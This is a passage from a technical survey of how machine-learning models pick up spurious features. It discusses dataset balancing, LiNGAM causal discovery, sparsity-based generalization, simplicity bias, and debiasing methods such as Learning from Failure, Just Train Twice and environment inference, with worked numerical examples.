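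Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the obvious remedy for word artifacts, balancing the dataset by adding or removing examples, can fail. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no word on its own indicates the label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would require as many negative examples of "very good" as positive ones, and a model could then learn nothing from the phrases. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels.

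Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would work, but doubt that it would be desirable. Texts leave much of their context unstated, so readers need default assumptions, such as that a question about "the president" means the current one. Balancing these defaults out of a dataset would prevent a model from learning them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some harmful correlations.

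Whether balancing removes artifacts depends on how people do it. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues calculate that small edits to existing texts remove word artifacts if the edits change the label half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the artifacts disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

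Gardner and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They agree that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use "amazing", and they object to the word only as a way to pass a test of understanding. Their assumption therefore describes the purpose of the task more than it describes reviews. It suits sentence pairs such as those in SNLI, where a word in one sentence shouldn't determine how that sentence relates to the other. It is much less convincing when one feature nearly determines the label. In the pooled data from processes A and B, for example, both features would count as artifacts under this assumption.

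### Causes act through simple functions

The test for word artifacts uses only how often a feature accompanies a label. When variables are continuous, the exact shape of their joint distribution contains more information, and under the right assumptions it shows which variable is the cause.

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) shows how to recover an entire causal diagram from i.i.d. observations, without experiments, multiple environments or information about timing. The model, usually called LiNGAM, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and that the diagram has no loops. The noise terms must be continuous, independent of one another and non-Gaussian (not shaped like a bell curve). These assumptions also rule out hidden common causes.

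Two variables are enough to see how the method works. Let X be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let N be independent noise with the same distribution, and let Y = X + N. Someone who observes only X and Y can compare the two possible directions:

1. Predict Y from X with a straight line. The best slope is 1, and the leftover error is N. It ranges from −1 to 1 whatever the value of X, so it is independent of X.
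2. Predict X from Y. The best slope is ½, and the leftover error is R = X − Y/2, which equals (X − N)/2. If Y is 0, then X and N cancel out and R can be anything from −1 to 1. If Y is 1, R lies between −½ and ½. If Y is 2, both X and N must be 1, and R is 0.

In the second direction, the range of the error depends on Y. The model requires noise that is independent of the cause, so Y cannot be the cause, and X must cause Y. Correlations alone would not show this, because R and Y are uncorrelated even though they are dependent.

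Now suppose that X and N follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with equal spread. On a plot of X against N, the evenly spread values fill a square, while the Gaussian values form a round cloud. Switching from X and N to Y and R rotates this plot by 45 degrees and rescales it. The square becomes a diamond, whose width varies with height. The round cloud keeps its shape, as in the proof by Locatello and colleagues. R is therefore independent of Y, and the model in which Y causes X fits perfectly.

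The result does not depend on the two spreads being equal. For Y = φX + N, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, give the reverse slope as

φ·var(X) / (φ²·var(X) + var(N))

They state that, if φ isn't zero, a linear model with independent noise fits in the reverse direction if and only if X and N are both Gaussian. One proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) applies in the same way. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Y and R are both weighted sums of X and N, so Y and R can be independent only if X and N are both Gaussian.

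For larger diagrams, Shimizu and colleagues use independent component analysis, which applies because the observed variables are linear mixtures of non-Gaussian noise terms. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the weights that convert the observed variables back into independent noise terms. Their order and scale are unknown at this stage.
2. Match each noise term to a variable, so that every noise term has a nonzero weight on its own variable. Because the diagram has no loops, only one matching achieves this.
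3. Rescale these weights to 1. The remaining weights, with their signs reversed, are the strengths of the causal arrows.
4. Sort the variables so that every arrow points forwards.

In the example above, the recovered noise terms are X and Y − X. The first involves X alone, so X has no observed cause.

The method works well on simulated data that meet its assumptions. With five variables and 10,000 observations, Shimizu and colleagues found 97.1% of the true arrows and left out 92.6% of the absent ones. With ten variables and only 1,000 observations, the figures were 80.6% and 78.0%.

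This matters for biased features because, if X₁ → Y → X₂ is a linear chain with non-Gaussian noise, enough i.i.d. data from one environment will show that X₁ causes the label Y and Y causes X₂. The theorem of Lin and colleagues still holds, but its rival process needs functions or noise that LiNGAM excludes. If the noise is Gaussian, the reversed chain fits just as well, so the data again cannot distinguish the two.

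Restrictions other than linearity can also make the direction identifiable. Peters and colleagues extend the result to curved relations with additive noise, where the exceptions fall into five special classes. For Gaussian noise, they describe another assumption that is sufficient, that every noise term has the same variance. This assumption depends on the units of measurement, because recording a length in feet instead of metres would change the variance of its noise. It therefore means little unless the variables have comparable units.

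The main weakness of all these methods is that their assumptions are hard to check. Shimizu and colleagues write that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions, and that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. They add that statistical tests can often detect violations, and recommend using their method to make educated guesses. *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) points out that nobody can know in advance whether the noise is Gaussian.

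An error in this assumption can go unnoticed. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) simulated data in which X causes Y and tested DirectLiNGAM, a popular version of the method. DirectLiNGAM found the right direction in 96% of runs when the noise was slightly too close to Gaussian. When the data were fully Gaussian, it favoured the wrong direction in 55% of runs, about as often as a coin toss would. The paper's own method tests both directions and can return "inconclusive". It found the right direction in only 70% of runs with the first kind of noise, but it correctly returned "inconclusive" on the Gaussian data.

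Hidden common causes can also leave the strength of an effect undetermined. Suppose that X = H + E, where H is a hidden variable and E is independent noise, and that Y = X + H plus further noise. X then affects Y with strength 1. But the same data also fit a model in which E is the hidden variable, H is the noise, and Y = 2X − E plus further noise, so that X affects Y with strength 2. Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen, in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, find that non-Gaussian data narrow the possibilities to a finite set of models, and sometimes to one. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) reports finding the causal direction more accurately than earlier methods when there are hidden causes, but its main tests again used simulated data with clearly non-Gaussian noise.

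Pooling data from different hospitals can also break the assumptions. If both noise terms are larger in one hospital than in another, large values of one will tend to occur with large values of the other in the pooled data. The noise terms are then dependent, even if they are independent within each hospital. The method therefore needs data from a single environment, or from environments that don't change several noise terms together.

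Photographs fit this model even less well. The label "bird" isn't a continuous quantity, and the shape and the sky have to be extracted from the pixels before the method can be applied. Similar methods exist for discrete variables, but they don't work in every case. They fail for processes A and B because randomly flipping a fair coin produces another fair coin, and the errors look independent in both directions. If X₁ were 1 in 80% of examples instead of half, and a random 25% of its values were still flipped to produce Y, X₁ would differ from Y in 8% of the examples with Y = 1 and 57% of those with Y = 0. Assuming that the errors are independent of the cause, we could then tell that X₁ comes first.

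### The right rule uses few features

Gardner and colleagues distrust rules that depend on a single feature. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, suggests nearly the opposite, but it is hard to say what counts as simple.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in the 1940s. In one modern version, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue after that, and "bleen" if it is blue until that date and green after that. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which is also consistent with being grue, so the same observations support two predictions for 2031, that emeralds will be green and that they will be blue. Goodman argued that the arbitrary date in its definition is not enough reason to reject "grue", because people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find our words arbitrary. They would have to define "green" as "grue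 until January 1, 2030 and bleen after that".

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, answer the riddle by counting features instead of words. They assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. In their model, an input has two features, the time t and a value e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on e, while the grue rule depends on both e and t. The first rule is therefore sparser, meaning that it depends on fewer features, whatever words people use to describe it.

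They give a similar example from machine learning. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. A rule that gives the correct answer when the pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow would fit the training data perfectly. Nobody expects a real network to behave like this, but the usual theory for i.i.d. data doesn't explain why.

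Their main theorem concerns inputs with n features and a true rule f that depends on at most k of them. The learner also considers only rules that depend on at most k features. With high probability, every such rule h that fits all the training examples will have an error of at most ε on the test distribution, provided that two conditions hold:

- The number of training examples is at least Õ((d + k log n)/ε). Here d measures the flexibility of the allowed rules once the k features have been chosen. It is their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of labels. The symbol Õ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors.
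- Training and test inputs have the same joint distribution on all the features used by f or h. They can differ in any way on the other features.

The term k log n accounts for not knowing which k of the n features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and the logarithm of nᵏ is k log n. The term grows slowly with n. For k = 5, raising n from a thousand to a million only doubles it, from about 35 to 69.

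The proof is short. Whether f and h agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, then f and h disagree equally often in both. Standard theory for i.i.d. data guarantees that they rarely disagree in training, so they also rarely disagree in testing.

A rule that fits the training data can fail in testing even when the two distributions match on the features of the true rule. Aaronson and colleagues give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The true rule is f = x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in training. The rule h = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, then fits every training example. If x₂ is always 1 in testing, h is always wrong, even if the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed. A learner could choose h only if it were allowed to use both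 features.

A version of the theorem also covers features whose training and testing distributions overlap without matching exactly. Suppose any event with a probability of at least ε in testing has at least r times that probability in training. The guarantee then holds with roughly 1/r times as many examples. If r is 0.1, the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many.

One objection is that the choice of features is arbitrary. If we replace x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference, a rule that used only x₁ now needs both new features. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n features to k weighted sums. Such a rule depends on a k-dimensional subspace of the inputs with either choice of features. The training and test data now have to match on the subspace that the true and learned rules span together.

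This bound does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but it can call for many more examples. A threshold on one weighted sum of n features has a VC dimension of n + 1, so the number of examples in the bound now grows in proportion to n. For a million features, a term of about 14 becomes a term of about a million. For some families of rules the VC dimension is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

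The extension also covers only features that mix in fixed proportions. Suppose we replace e by a feature that equals e until 2030 and 1 − e afterwards. With this feature and the time as inputs, the grue rule needs one feature and the green rule needs two. The labels raise the same problem. If observers had recorded "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", the sparsest rule would be that emeralds are grue. The answer to Goodman therefore depends on the assumption that some features and labels are more basic than others. This assumption may well be true of human senses, but it comes from outside the data.

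Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that the same holds for every notion of simplicity. In their example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits these observations and predicts 0 for the input 0. The formula x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits them but predicts 9. Each formula belongs to a family of only 361 functions, so family size doesn't favour either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland also argue that past success cannot justify a preference for simple rules without some earlier preference, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem.

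Aaronson and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on US census data from 2024. They trained a model on 81,451 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of them from the features usually chosen for this task. They penalized the size of the model's weights, which set many weights to zero, and a stronger penalty left fewer columns in use. The accuracies below are averages over five runs and give equal weight to high and low earners.

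| Columns in use | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in California barely changes between 102 and 702 columns, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. The sparser models transferred better, but nobody could have found the peak at 102 columns from the Californian data. Choosing by held-out accuracy would have selected the model with 449 columns, which lost only about half a point in Texas. The researchers treat the experiment as an illustration. They compared the distribution of each column separately, but the theorem requires the joint distribution to match, and they don't know which features the true rule uses.

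Users of the theorem face the same difficulty. They could use unlabelled data from the new setting to check whether the features of the learned rule have changed, but they couldn't do this for the true rule because they don't know which features it uses.

### Shape and sky

Sparsity is a good reason to ignore an odd pixel that complicates an otherwise correct rule, but a biased feature can replace the correct feature instead of adding to the rule. Suppose images have one feature for the bird's shape and another for the sky, and every training picture has either both or neither. "Shape means bird" and "sky means bird" each use one feature and make no training errors, so sparsity gives no reason to choose between them.

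The theorem doesn't rule out the sky rule either. Suppose that the true rule uses the shape, the learned rule uses the sky, and the pictures are distributed as follows:

| Picture | Training | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Bird shape and sky | 50% | 25% |
| Bird shape, no sky | 0% | 25% |
| Sky, no bird shape | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 50% | 25% |

In both settings, half of the pictures show a bird and half show sky, so the distribution of each feature is unchanged. But their joint distribution changes, so the theorem's condition fails. The sky rule's error rate rises from 0 to 50%. The version of the theorem for overlapping distributions doesn't help, because pictures in which shape and sky disagree never occur in training, so r is zero.

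Aaronson and colleagues also bound the test error when labels are noisy, but on Colored MNIST the bound rules out nothing. The bound is (opt + λ)/r, plus a small ε. Here opt is the lowest training error of any allowed rule, which is the colour rule's 15%, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for any one rule, which is the shape rule's 25% + 25%. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 0.46. The bound comes to about 140%, which is above the maximum possible error of 100%, and the colour rule's actual test error is 90%.

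These calculations treat the shape and the sky as one feature each. If each pixel is a feature instead, sparsity can favour the sky, because one blue pixel in a corner may predict "bird" quite well, while the outline of a bird takes many pixels. The assumption of Gardner and colleagues would count that blue pixel as an artifact and favour the outline, which cannot be recognised from any single pixel.

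## The view that the biased feature is the one a model learns first

A blue pixel and the outline of a bird also differ in how easily a network learns them. Several methods use this difference to guess which feature is biased. They train one network to pick up whichever feature is easiest to learn, treat that feature as the biased one, and train a second network to rely on something else. With these methods, nobody has to list the possible biased features or record where each example came from.

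These methods rest on two premises. The first is that networks learn simple features before complex ones, and often instead of them. The second is that the biased feature is simpler than the right one in the task at hand. Experiments can test the first, but the second is an assumption about the task.

### Simplicity as a number of cuts

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour is right except on polar bears. One that uses shape is right almost every time, but it needs a more complicated rule.

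They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The decision boundary is the border between the inputs a classifier labels one way and those it labels the other. When the feature is a single number, each piece is one cut on a line. One cut is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, but it takes four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the line.

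Shah and colleagues built datasets with one simple, single-cut feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroys its relation to the label. Shuffling all the complex features made no difference to the predictions, but shuffling the simple one reduced the network to guessing, even when there were 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

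The same thing happened with images. Each image had either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks from the photographs alone.

Networks can even rely on a simple, easily learned feature when more accurate ones are available, although training is meant to minimize error. In another experiment, the single-cut feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every complex feature (now with seven bands) predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution.

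This evidence has limits. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. But nobody has counted the linear pieces needed to recognise a bird's shape in a photograph. There are also exceptions. On one dataset in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021), a straight boundary could separate the classes, but networks relied on the linear feature alone only when it lay along certain input directions that suited their architecture.

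The second premise, that spurious features are simple, has much less support. Shah and colleagues state it as a hypothesis, but their experiments don't test it.

### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that a misleading correlation does harm only when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the intended one. They used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, in which 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's usual colour. They also used photographs of ten kinds of object, each usually shown with its own kind of visual distortion. They then had the network name the colour or the distortion instead of the digit or the object. Every combination was equally common in the test images.

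| Network has to name | Misleading feature | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | Distortion | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Distortion | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy in this way and "benign" if it doesn't. They attribute the drop in accuracy to colour being easier to learn than digits, but this is partly circular, since the evidence that colour is easier is that networks rely on it. The way the error changes during training is more independent evidence. With a malignant bias, the error on images that fit the correlation quickly falls to almost nothing, while the error on the other images first rises and only later falls, whereas with a benign bias the two curves are almost the same.

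The method uses this difference in timing. It trains two networks at once:

1. The biased network has the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The effect is to multiply each example's usual influence on training by p^q. If q is 1, an example with p = 0.9 has its influence multiplied by 0.9, and one with p = 0.1 by only 0.1. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy.
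2. The second network has the ordinary loss, −log p, but each example counts with weight W = L_B/(L_B + L_D). Here L_B is the ordinary loss of the biased network on that example and L_D is that of the second network.

Suppose the second network still gives the correct label of each of two images a probability of 0.5, so L_D is 0.69 for both. The first image is a digit in its usual colour, and the biased network gives its correct label a probability of 0.99. L_B is then 0.01 and the weight is about 0.01. The other image is a digit in an unusual colour, and the biased network gives its correct label a probability of 0.01. L_B is then 4.6 and the weight is about 0.87. The second network therefore learns mostly from images whose colour is misleading.

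With 99% of the training images in their usual colours, this method raised accuracy on the balanced test from 50.3% to 74.0%. The gain depended on the unusual loss in the first step. A biased network trained with the ordinary loss learned something about digits as well as colours, and the second network then scored only 49.9%.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs human knowledge, but only a yes-or-no answer about whether the bias in the dataset follows the pattern they observed. Someone who wants to classify colours should answer no.

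### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure with no special loss:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

One test used Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images by the paper's count, but 19.1% of the images the first network misclassified. That network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Repeating all the misclassified images in training raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 72.6% to 86.7%.

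The pool from processes A and B shows why this can work. Let shape be X₁ and colour be X₂, and suppose the first network follows colour. It classifies 8,500 of 10,000 images correctly and 1,500 incorrectly. Shape matches the label in 6,375 of the correctly classified images and 1,125 of the misclassified ones, which is 75% of each group. Weighting each misclassified image about 5.7 times as heavily gives the two groups equal total weight. Colour then matches the label half the time, which is no better than chance, while shape still matches 75% of the time. Ordinary training on the reweighted images will therefore favour shape.

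The calculation is the same whether process A or process B generated the images. Under process B, colour is the invariant feature, and the method has discarded it.

The first network also has to stop training at the right time. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network went through the data 40 to 60 times, and less well outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose settings like this one using a small set of images with group labels, which already show which feature is biased. They leave open why networks that stop early consistently pick up the biased feature in their datasets.

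### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the first network to reconstruct the missing environments. They call it the reference model, and their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually in the ordinary way, and then keep it fixed.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups across which the reference model's output is as unstable a guide to the label as possible. Each example has an adjustable probability of belonging to either group, and the method tunes these probabilities to find the worst case.
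3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new network with a method that favours features whose relation to the label is the same in both, such as invariant risk minimization.

Their Proposition 1 describes the ideal case for binary features and labels. If the true environments differ in how often the biased feature matches the label, a reference model that uses only the biased feature violates invariance as much as any model can. Conversely, for such a model, the division that violates invariance most puts all examples in which the biased feature matches the label in one group and the rest in the other.

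The same 10,000 images show what such a division does, and what happens if the reference model follows shape instead:

| Reference model follows | Group | Images | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Model is right | 8,500 | 100% | 75% |
| Colour | Model is wrong | 1,500 | 0% | 75% |
| Shape | Model is right | 7,500 | 85% | 100% |
| Shape | Model is wrong | 2,500 | 85% | 0% |

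Whichever feature the reference model follows looks completely unstable and the other looks perfectly stable, so the last step can only confirm what the reference model has already determined.

When the reference model relies on the biased feature, the inferred groups can be more useful than real environments. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two true environments, a much smaller difference than the 100% and 0% in the inferred groups. Creager and colleagues report 68.4% test accuracy with inferred groups and 65.5% with the true environments. On Waterbirds, their method raised accuracy on the worst combination from 60.3% to 78.7%.

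The researchers also showed how the method fails. They varied the share of Colored MNIST labels that contradict the digit's shape, which is normally 25%, while colour still matched the label 85% of the time on average. When more than 20% of labels contradicted the shape, the inferred groups worked at least as well as the true environments. When fewer than 10% did, shape was the more accurate feature, and ordinary training learned it and did well. The reference model also followed shape, so the method treated shape as the biased feature and failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule that used only colour, the method worked at every share they tested.

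### Swapping colour and shape

That experiment changed the strength of a feature. Lin and colleagues left the strengths alone and changed which feature was invariant. Their reversed version of Colored MNIST has the same pooled distribution as the original, but in its test environment it is shape that matches the label only 10% of the time. They ran the same methods on both versions:

| Method | Original, training | Original, test | Swapped, training | Swapped, test |
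|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, true environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

A network trained in the ordinary way relies on colour in both versions, because colour is easier to learn and more accurate in the pool. Relying on colour is a mistake in the original version but correct in the swapped one. The score of 80.1% is a little below the 85% that colour alone would give, probably because the network also relies slightly on shape, which is nearly always misleading in the test.

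Environment inference produces a network that relies on shape in both versions. Its reference model learns colour, and dividing the data into groups then makes colour look unstable, so the final network avoids it. Relying on shape raises the test score by more than 50 points in the original version and lowers it by more than 60 in the swapped version.

Learning from Failure mostly followed colour in both versions, so it failed even on the kind of bias it was meant to remove. Label noise may be the reason. In the experiments by Nam and colleagues, the digit always determined the label, so an image that the biased network got wrong was a good example of the right rule. Here, a quarter of the images that the biased network gets wrong have labels that contradict the digit.

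Invariant risk minimization is the only method in the table that had the true environment labels, and the only one that did well on both versions. It came within nine points of the 75% possible using shape in the original version, and almost reached the 85% possible using colour in the swapped version.

The training scores show this more directly. For each of the three methods that saw only pooled images, training accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points between the two versions. These methods could not tell the versions apart, so they learned much the same rule for both. Invariant risk minimization learned a different rule for each version, so its training accuracy differs by 13.5 points.

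These methods can gain little on average over the two tests. A rule that used only colour would average 47.5%, and one that used only shape would average 42.5%. Ordinary training averages 47.3%, Learning from Failure 47.7% and environment inference 42.5%. Invariant risk minimization averages 75.6%.

The experiment shows that the second premise, not the data, accounts for the success of environment inference on the original benchmark. Defenders of these methods could fairly reply that the swapped version is contrived, since people rarely collect handwritten digits to study their colours, but that objection is about how often the premise holds. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, and some have done so.

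### Three attempts to state the assumption

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that inferred groups must meet. It assumes that the invariant and biased features are independent of each other among examples with the same label.

The first condition, "falsity exposure", requires the groups to reveal every biased feature. Anything computed from the biased features that carries information about the label must predict the label better in some groups than in others. Otherwise it will be mistaken for an invariant feature.

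Dividing examples by whether a reference model is right can violate this condition when there are two biased features. Suppose that colour matches the label 90% of the time and a small patch in the corner matches it 80% of the time. A reference model that makes the best prediction from these two features always follows colour, so it is right exactly when colour matches the label. Colour then matches in 100% of one group and 0% of the other, but the patch matches in 80% of both, so invariant training will reject colour and keep the patch.

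The second condition, "label balance", requires each class to make up the same share of every group. If birds make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, an ambiguous outline is more likely to be a bird in the first group. Even the bird's shape then relates differently to the label in the two groups, and the final network can compensate only by using biased features to infer the group. On a large collection of sentence pairs, environment inference produced one group with 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, and another with only 0.17.

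To meet both conditions, Chen, Xiong and colleagues divide the examples by the reference model's output until that output no longer predicts the label within any group, and then reweight the examples to balance the labels. They tested this on digits with both a misleading colour and a misleading patch. With a reference model that used exactly the biased features, their method reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for simply dividing the examples by whether the reference model was right. The best possible score was about 75%, and they used test data to choose the settings in both cases.

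Their guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only biased features and predicts the label as well as those features allow. The two conditions describe how to use such a model, but pooled data can't show that a particular model meets these requirements.

Chen, Bian and colleagues observe that, for graphs, one earlier method suits cases where the biased piece is the better predictor of the label, and another suits cases where the invariant piece is. Their method, GALA, is meant to handle both, assuming that the same piece is the better predictor in every environment. It separates the graphs that its assistant model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups.

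GALA did well in four tests with artificial graphs. When the invariant piece matched the label at a rate of 0.8 and the biased piece at 0.6, it scored 84.3%. When the rates were 0.7 and 0.9, it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. But no two of the four tests differ only in which piece is invariant and which is biased, so they don't include a pair like processes A and B, which the assumption doesn't distinguish.

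The proof for GALA avoids this problem by adding a condition. Roughly, among graphs with the same label, the biased pieces in those the assistant model classifies correctly must give no information about the biased pieces in those it misclassifies. This again assumes that the assistant model's errors separate the examples along the biased feature.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, state the assumption in terms of learning speed. Let α be the share of training examples in which the biased feature agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the biased and the correct feature. Their condition is

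βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples in which the biased feature agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees. If a background agrees with the label 95% of the time, the factor is 0.9, and the background has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If the background agrees 60% of the time, the factor is 0.2, and the background has to be more than five times as strong.

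When the condition holds, Fazla and Hashemi prove that during an early period of training, the expected output is on the correct side for every example where the biased feature agrees with the label, and on the wrong side for every other example. The loss at that stage can therefore be used to identify the examples that go against the biased feature, however strong their correct features are. The proof applies to a simplified model of data and to very wide networks, whose training is easier to analyse.

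The method trains one network to exaggerate whatever it learns early, and a second to learn what the first has missed. It then selects a tenth of the training data using the losses of both networks and no group labels, and trains an ordinary network on this subset. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training with balanced classes.

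The condition is clearer than "the bias is easier to learn", but it is just as hard to check. Fazla and Hashemi treat the two strengths as unknown. A researcher can use early losses to find the examples that go against the fast feature, but not to establish that this feature is the biased one.

### Is simplicity a sign of truth or of bias?

These methods distrust a feature because it is simple, while Aaronson, Lee and Li trust rules because they are sparse. The two views look like direct opposites, but they measure different things. Sparsity counts the features that a rule uses. Shah and colleagues count the pieces in its boundary. Three rules show that the counts can disagree:

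| Rule | Features used | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One cut on one feature | 1 | 1 |
| Five alternating bands on one feature | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted sum of 100 features above a threshold | 100 | 1 |

A preference for sparsity strongly favors the second rule over the third, but the third is simpler when measured by the number of linear pieces. Learning speed is a separate measure because, under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, it depends on how strong a feature is and how often it agrees with the label, and neither count includes those.

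The two views also address different errors. Sparsity rules out needless additions to a correct rule, like the red pixel in the pictures of cats and dogs, but not a biased feature that replaces the correct one, like the sky. Learning from Failure and similar methods target such replacements. A network's preference for simple rules helps keep it from using the red pixel but can also lead it to use the sky.

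Treating the easiest feature as biased fails when that feature is the right one, as in the swapped version of Colored MNIST. It can also fail when the biased feature is harder to learn than the right one, because the first network then learns the right rule and the second learns to avoid it. If no feature is biased, the examples the first network gets wrong are difficult or mislabelled, and giving them extra weight can make the final network worse.

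Judging whether the first feature a model learns is biased requires some idea of how hard the task should be. Recognising a bird in any pose and setting should take more than detecting one blue pixel, so a network that does it accurately early in training has probably learned a shortcut. Sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones may take only colour, so the first feature a network learns for that task could well be the correct one.

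## The view that training data must come from differing environments

If somebody has recorded where each example came from, we can check whether the feature a network learns first is the biased one. Suppose the 10,000 examples from process A or process B arrive as two files of 5,000, one for each environment, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. Under process A, shape's match rate is the same in both files and colour's differs by ten points. Under process B, the reverse is true. Chance would typically produce a difference of less than one point in files this size, so we can tell which process generated the data by comparing the match rates.

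Real problems are harder because there may be hundreds of features, the features may have to be extracted from pixels, and the environments may differ only slightly or in ways that don't show which features are biased.

### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this comparison into a method for finding the direct causes of a label. They assume that some set of features, S\*, predicts the label through the same linear formula in every environment. The formula's errors must be independent of those features and have the same distribution in every environment, but the features themselves can have any distribution. The direct causes form such a set if no environment involves an intervention on the label itself.

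The method has three steps:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set, and test whether a single formula using that set fits all the environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the features that belong to every set that passed.

A quick version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same average and variance in each environment.

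If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature belongs to S\*. This is because S\* passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, any feature common to all the sets that passed must belong to S\*. With ten features there are 1,024 sets to test, and many of those tests may go wrong, but the guarantee depends only on the test of S\*. Wrongly accepting another set can only shorten the list of reported features.

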